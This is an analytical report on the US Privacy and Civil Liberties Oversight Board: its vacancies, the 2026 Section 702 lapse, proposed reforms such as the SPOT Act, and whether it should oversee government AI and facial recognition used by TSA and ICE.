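The board's vacancies also matter to companies that move personal data from Europe to the United States. European law requires the data to have essentially equivalent protection after it arrives, and the EU's highest court struck down two earlier transfer agreements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The current agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, depends on an order in which President Biden limited surveillance and gave Europeans a way to complain. He also invited the board to review the agencies' new procedures and to check every year whether the complaint system works.

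A coalition letter published by the Brennan Center for Justice (2025) warned that weakening the board "heightens the risk that the Framework will fail court review in Europe". The framework survived its first test in September 2025, when the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French legislator, who then appealed. But the court assessed the agreement as it stood in 2023, when the board had a quorum, so the ruling offers little reassurance about the period since.

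### The Section 702 debate of 2026

The expiry of Section 702 in June 2026 was a practical test of the reduced board. The fair way to judge it is to compare what the board gave Congress this time with what it gave Congress before the 2024 renewal. Nothing suggests that a full board would have prevented the lapse, since lawmakers had been fighting over the same searches for years.

Before the 2024 vote, Congress had the board's full 2023 report, with recommendations from both the majority and the dissenters. In 2026 it had only the staff's favorable report on RISAA's restraints. The staff report was useful because the 2023 report predates those restraints. But the agency had only one member, and lawmakers received no separate statement of the case for the opposite conclusion.

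The freeze on new projects also limited the board. In the last days before the deadline, Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. A post from the EFF, which Techdirt republished, called Pulte entirely unqualified and argued that the appointment showed why the surveillance power needed reform. A working board could have examined questions such as whether political appointees can misuse Section 702 data and which safeguards would stop them, but the staff could not open a project on this.

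Surveillance has continued despite the lapse. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the FISA court renewed its approval on March 17, 2026, so the government can compel companies to help until March 2027. The ruling is still secret and overdue for release, and EPIC has sued to obtain it while Congress considers whether to renew the law. The missed deadline appears to be the 180-day limit for declassifying significant FISA court opinions, which the board's majority recommended in 2023 and RISAA adopted.

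## What reforms have been proposed, and should the board oversee AI and biometrics?

Since 2014, members of Congress have proposed giving the board a wider mandate, the power to issue its own subpoenas, and full-time members, but Congress has enacted almost none of these changes. They would have strengthened a working board but would not have stopped a president from removing its members. Most of the proposals on AI would still leave the board unable to review the face-scanning app that immigration agents now use, although the app relies on the same matching service as an airport program that the board's staff has examined.

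### The SPOT Act and later bills

The most ambitious plan is still the *Strengthening Privacy, Oversight, and Transparency Act*, or SPOT Act, sponsored by Senators Ron Wyden and Tom Udall and Representatives Tulsi Gabbard, then a Democrat, and Trey Gowdy, a Republican. A first version in 2014 did not move forward, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers want stronger privacy board*, and the four tried again in May 2015. LegiScan's *Strengthening Privacy, Oversight, and Transparency Act* (2015) shows that the Senate version died in the Judiciary Committee and the House version got no further than a subcommittee.

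The bill would have added the words "and conduct foreign intelligence activities" after "terrorism" in the board's purposes and duties, allowing it to review all foreign intelligence collection under Executive Order 12333 instead of only the counterterrorism part. The board could also have sent subpoenas directly to people and companies outside the government. All members would have worked full time for higher pay, and each would have stayed past the end of a term until a successor took over. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies could have taken privacy complaints straight to the board.

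Mark Jaycox, who supported the bill, told The Daily Dot that the board had to look at surveillance programs "holistically" to police them, and that part-time members had too little time to do so.

Congress later addressed two of the same problems. Its 2018 fix for hiring staff without a chairman resembled the SPOT Act's, but it capped service after a term expires at one year, while the SPOT Act would have let members stay longer. Under the SPOT Act's rule, a court victory for Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc could still bring both back, and with Beth Williams they would make a quorum. But a president could also use that rule to keep favored members in office for years without asking the Senate to confirm anyone.

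Some lawmakers wanted a weaker board. In 2016 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have confined the board to the privacy and civil liberties of "United States persons", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *2017 Intelligence Bill Would Constrain Privacy Board*. Senators Martin Heinrich and Mazie Hirono dissented. The board's statute contains no such limit today. With one, the board could hardly have taken on its role in the agreement on European data.

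The main recent bill is more modest than the SPOT Act. In March 2026, the Democrats Wyden and Elizabeth Warren and the Republicans Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which went to the Judiciary Committee. It would protect intelligence employees and contractors from reprisals when they lawfully give information to the board. It would also raise the limit on staff pay to the most that any intelligence agency pays for a comparable job.

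The bill would give the board more information and require more reporting from it. Inspectors general would send it their audits of FISA applications, and the director of national intelligence would report to it each year on datasets that contain Americans' information. According to a summary from Senator Lee's office, the board would have to report publicly on how the government uses religion, race, ethnicity, national origin and constitutionally protected speech in FISA applications and the investigations behind them. Many FISA applications concern spies rather than terrorists, so this duty would take the board slightly beyond its present counterterrorism mandate.

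In April, Lee and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a second bill, the *SAFE Act* (2026), which would give the auditing work to the Justice Department and inspectors general. None of its section titles mentions the board. Neither bill has become law.

### What each remedy would leave unsolved

The SPOT Act did not include protection from removal, which has since become the most pressing issue. A month after the dismissals, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in *Watching the Watchers*. Nojeim said that if the dismissed members lost in court, the only hope for a credible board would be a new law protecting its members from arbitrary dismissal.

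| Fault | Proposed remedy | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate covers only terrorism | Add foreign intelligence (SPOT Act) | Immigration enforcement and ordinary policing stay outside |
| The attorney general controls subpoenas | Let the board issue them (SPOT Act) | An agency could still withhold its own records |
| The staff is small | Match intelligence agencies' pay (2026 surveillance bill) | Higher pay limits do not provide more money or more posts |
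| Most members work part time | Make every seat full time (SPOT Act) | Some experts would not give up their other jobs |
| The president can dismiss members | Write removal protection into the statute (Nojeim) | Courts might strike it down, and the president could still leave seats empty |
| Seats stay empty after terms end | Keep members until successors arrive (SPOT Act) | Seats would still empty through dismissals and resignations |

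None of the remedies in the table would require a president to nominate anyone. The SPOT Act's rule on expired terms comes closest to automatic succession, but it would not have helped in January 2025.

### The board's work on facial recognition and AI

The board already has some experience with biometrics, the use of physical features such as faces and fingerprints to identify people. Its largest project on the subject examined facial recognition in airports. The work took six years, according to The Record, and the staff published the results on May 9, 2025.

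The review covered two ways the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) matches faces. At ordinary checkpoints, a machine compares a traveler's face with the photo on their ID. In the faster PreCheck Touchless lanes, a computer searches many stored photos for the traveler's face. The second method needs a database and can pick the wrong person from it, so it raises more privacy questions.

News coverage of the findings differed. The Washington Times (2025) called them "a relatively clean bill of health", because the staff found that the technology could match faces to documents better than human screeners and that voluntary use reduced the risk of abuse. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) emphasized a failure of internal oversight. The chief privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department,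 had not carried out a privacy review required by the department's own directive, and TSA had published no schedule for such reviews. The two accounts are compatible, since a program can work well without proper oversight.

The staff recommended that facial recognition stay optional and that TSA explain it better. But TSA intended to expand the technology to 430 airports and "eventually make it mandatory," according to a summary from Senator Jeff Merkley, who had introduced a bill on the subject the day before.

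There is also evidence that many travelers do not know they can refuse. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies bias in AI, collected 420 reports from travelers at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology*, 99 percent said that nobody had told them aloud that they could refuse, and half did not report seeing a sign. The travelers who sent in reports were probably more critical than average, so the figures may not hold for everyone. Still, if even a much smaller share of travelers do not know they can refuse, the program's main safeguard is weaker in practice than on paper.

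The board has done much less on AI more broadly. In May 2024 it asked for public comments on the role of AI in counterterrorism. EPIC (2024) replied that agencies should not use facial recognition for surveillance at all. The board has since published no report on AI in general. The closest, apart from the airport review, is a staff report on the tools the FBI uses to gather publicly available information.

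### Proposals to give the board a role in AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created to study AI and defense, made the first major proposal. Its final report, in March 2021, recommended strengthening the board's ability to advise on and oversee the government's use of AI for counterterrorism, according to the law firm Wiley's *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021). The commission thus did not propose widening the board's mandate.

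The commission's reasons apply well beyond terrorism. In *Upholding Democratic Values*, a chapter of the NSCAI report, the commission warned that AI can combine scattered records into a revealing picture of a person's life. It also noted that systems can change as their data changes, so a program that passes a review once may need testing again, which would be hard for a board that takes six years over one program.

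The commission also proposed an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. In The Hill's *Caution ahead*, some commissioners and board members jointly supported a temporary task force. But EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) objected that the commission had not asked Congress to enact any substantive limits on the government's use of AI.

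Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey go further in Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. They want an overseer for all AI in national security systems, because the White House budget office had exempted those systems from its rules on AI that affects people's rights. They would accept either the board or a new body modeled on it. They think the board has generally made secret programs more open, though they acknowledge criticism of its "weak report" on Executive Order 12333.

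In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues that a different statute, the Privacy Act of 1974, needs wider coverage and independent oversight. The act governs the records that federal agencies keep about citizens and permanent residents, whatever the purpose of the records.

### One matching service, two uses

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs a face-matching system called the Traveler Verification Service. TSA uses it to identify people in the Touchless lanes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses it through Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets agents identify people they meet.

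According to a DHS document described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, an agent photographs someone, and ICE's facial recognition app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the agent can use the phone's camera to capture fingerprints and search a separate database. Biometric Update's *ICE's facial recognition app raises alarms over expansion of domestic surveillance* reports that the app also draws on the State Department's visa and passport photos. According to Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group, it apparently searches photos from CBP's Trusted Traveler programs as well. Photos that people provided to get through airports faster may therefore now be part of a tool for immigration arrests.

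Travelers can decline the airport face scan, but people whom ICE stops cannot decline a scan by its app, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. A match can show an agent the person's nationality and whether a judge has ordered their deportation. Illinois and Chicago have sued DHS over the app.

The board's mandate covers the airport lane because checkpoint screening protects aviation from terrorism. It probably does not cover ICE's use of the app. The department's description on DHS AI Explorer lists the app's purposes as immigration enforcement, authorized investigations and the protection of victims. The board could argue that some of those investigations concern terrorism, but that would bring only a small part of ICE's use under its mandate.

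The board can partly get around this limit when it reviews the airport system, because it can reasonably ask who else searches the travelers' photos. It has followed data across this kind of boundary before, in a report on how the National Counterterrorism Center handles information unrelated to terrorism. That approach could show that ICE searches the photos, but it would not let the board examine whether agents stop the right people or what happens after a false match.

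| Rule | Airport lane | ICE's app |
|---|---|---|
| Current mandate | Yes | Mostly no |
| SPOT Act | Yes | Mostly no, because immigration arrests are not foreign intelligence |
| AI commission's plan of 2021 | Yes | Mostly no |
| Surveillance bill of 2026 | Yes | Mostly no |
| Oversight of AI in national security systems | Yes, if the board keeps its current mandate | Probably no |
| Independent Privacy Act oversight | Probably yes | Probably yes, for citizens and permanent residents |

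(The "yes" entries assume a quorum.)

An overseer limited to national security systems would probably not cover Mobile Fortify. In federal law, that term mainly means intelligence, military and classified systems. DHS lists the app in its public AI inventory, which generally excludes such systems.

To give the board clear authority over both uses, Congress would have to define the board's mandate by what an agency does to people, such as scanning their faces, rather than by the agency's purpose in doing it. The SPOT Act would have added a second purpose to the mandate. That would help with spying programs, but agencies can use AI and biometrics for almost any purpose and can quickly reuse a system for a new purpose.

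### Objections to a wider role

A board with such a small budget and staff could easily take on too much. Supporters of a wider mandate can answer that the board chooses its projects, so more authority would let it pick the most intrusive programs instead of only those with a link to terrorism. This is a good answer as long as Congress does not also fill the board's time with required reports, which the 2026 surveillance bill would begin to do. Overseeing AI would also require technical skills like Felten's, and nobody has taken his seat.

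The objection that the board would duplicate the work of inspectors general and agency privacy officers is more serious in the face-matching example than in most. TSA, CBP and ICE all belong to DHS and share one inspector general, so the board's usual advantage, its ability to follow data between departments, matters less. But the airport review shows that an office may fail to perform a duty it has been assigned. The board can also judge whether a program's rules are good enough, while auditors mostly check whether officials followed them. A sensible division would leave routine audits to inspectors general and send the results to the board, as the 2026 bill proposes for FISA applications.

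In 2016, a board spokesperson told The Intercept that a bill approved by the House Intelligence Committee could discourage agencies from asking the board for advice. The bill would have required the board to tell Congress whenever it disagreed with an intelligence agency, even in informal discussions. David Medine, who had just left as chairman, compared the board's relationship with agencies to that between lawyers and clients, and said agencies might come to the board later and reveal less. Jake Laperruque of the Constitution Project, a bipartisan think tank, said that if Congress wanted more answers from the board, it should give the board subpoena power and enough money and staff.

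The board's warning is plausible, and it matters for AI because an agency can change a system more cheaply before buying it than after. But when the board advises in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the advice achieved anything. The current rule is a reasonable balance, because it requires the board to report advice that the government overrode but not every disagreement over a draft.

EPIC's complaint about the AI commission points to a limit that no reform of the board would remove. The board can recommend that face scans stay optional, but only Congress, a court or the executive branch can require it. If lawmakers treat the board's reviews as a substitute for binding rules, more oversight could make a harmful program easier to defend.

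### Other overseers

Congress could assign oversight of AI and biometrics to one of its own agencies. Brewminate's *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Expanding* considers the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and already assesses new technology. The president cannot dismiss GAO's head. But the article questions whether GAO has enough authority to change how agencies behave, and says the board also has a mixed record.

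Another option would be a new commission inside the legislative branch, like the 9/11 Commission, which had its own subpoena power. This would sacrifice the advisory half of the board's job. If agencies might hold back from a board that reports its advice to Congress, they would be even less likely to show early drafts to an arm of Congress. Intelligence agencies might also resist handing over classified records, which the present board has a clear right to obtain.

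Independent Privacy Act oversight would fit the face-matching example best, because the act applies to records about both immigration and terrorism. But the overseer would need a much larger staff than the board's to cover the whole government. If Congress placed it in the executive branch, a president could also try to dismiss its leaders.

### What could pass after *Trump v. Slaughter*?

Most of these reforms do not depend on *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress can widen the mandate, raise staff pay, protect whistleblowers and make members full time even if the president can still dismiss them.

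Removal protection is the exception. Stating it explicitly in the statute would fix the main weakness in the dismissed members' case, but courts would uphold it only if they accepted that the board exercises no executive power. Letting the board issue subpoenas directly would make that harder to argue, because it could then compel private people to testify. Congress may therefore have to choose between removal protection and direct subpoena power. Giving up direct subpoenas would probably do less harm, since no attorney general is known to have refused a board request for a subpoena. A body in the legislative branch would avoid most of the constitutional problem.

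Congress could also make vacancies less damaging. Nextgov reports that the staff now publishes under rules the board adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. A statute could give those rules a firmer legal basis and specify who may approve a staff report when the board has no members, as may happen from late January 2027. The statute would not make the reports more independent. Wyden said that "no one should fall for" the 2026 report on Section 702, which he dismissed as the work of a former Trump appointee.

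Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so the one that takes office in January 2027 will have to reintroduce them. The government can compel companies to help with Section 702 surveillance only until March 2027, as Rijo reports, so the administration has a reason to accept some conditions in return for a renewal. The pay and whistleblower provisions look like the easiest to include, since they have sponsors in both parties and don't directly reduce the president's power. Trump would be much less likely to sign removal protection, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

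No law can guarantee that a president will nominate members whom the Senate will confirm, but the Senate can press for nominations to the board by delaying other nominees. Congress could also make a future renewal of Section 702 lapse early if the board went too long without a quorum. That would give a president who wanted to keep the surveillance power a reason to fill the seats, but it would also put an intelligence program at risk whenever the Senate was slow to confirm.
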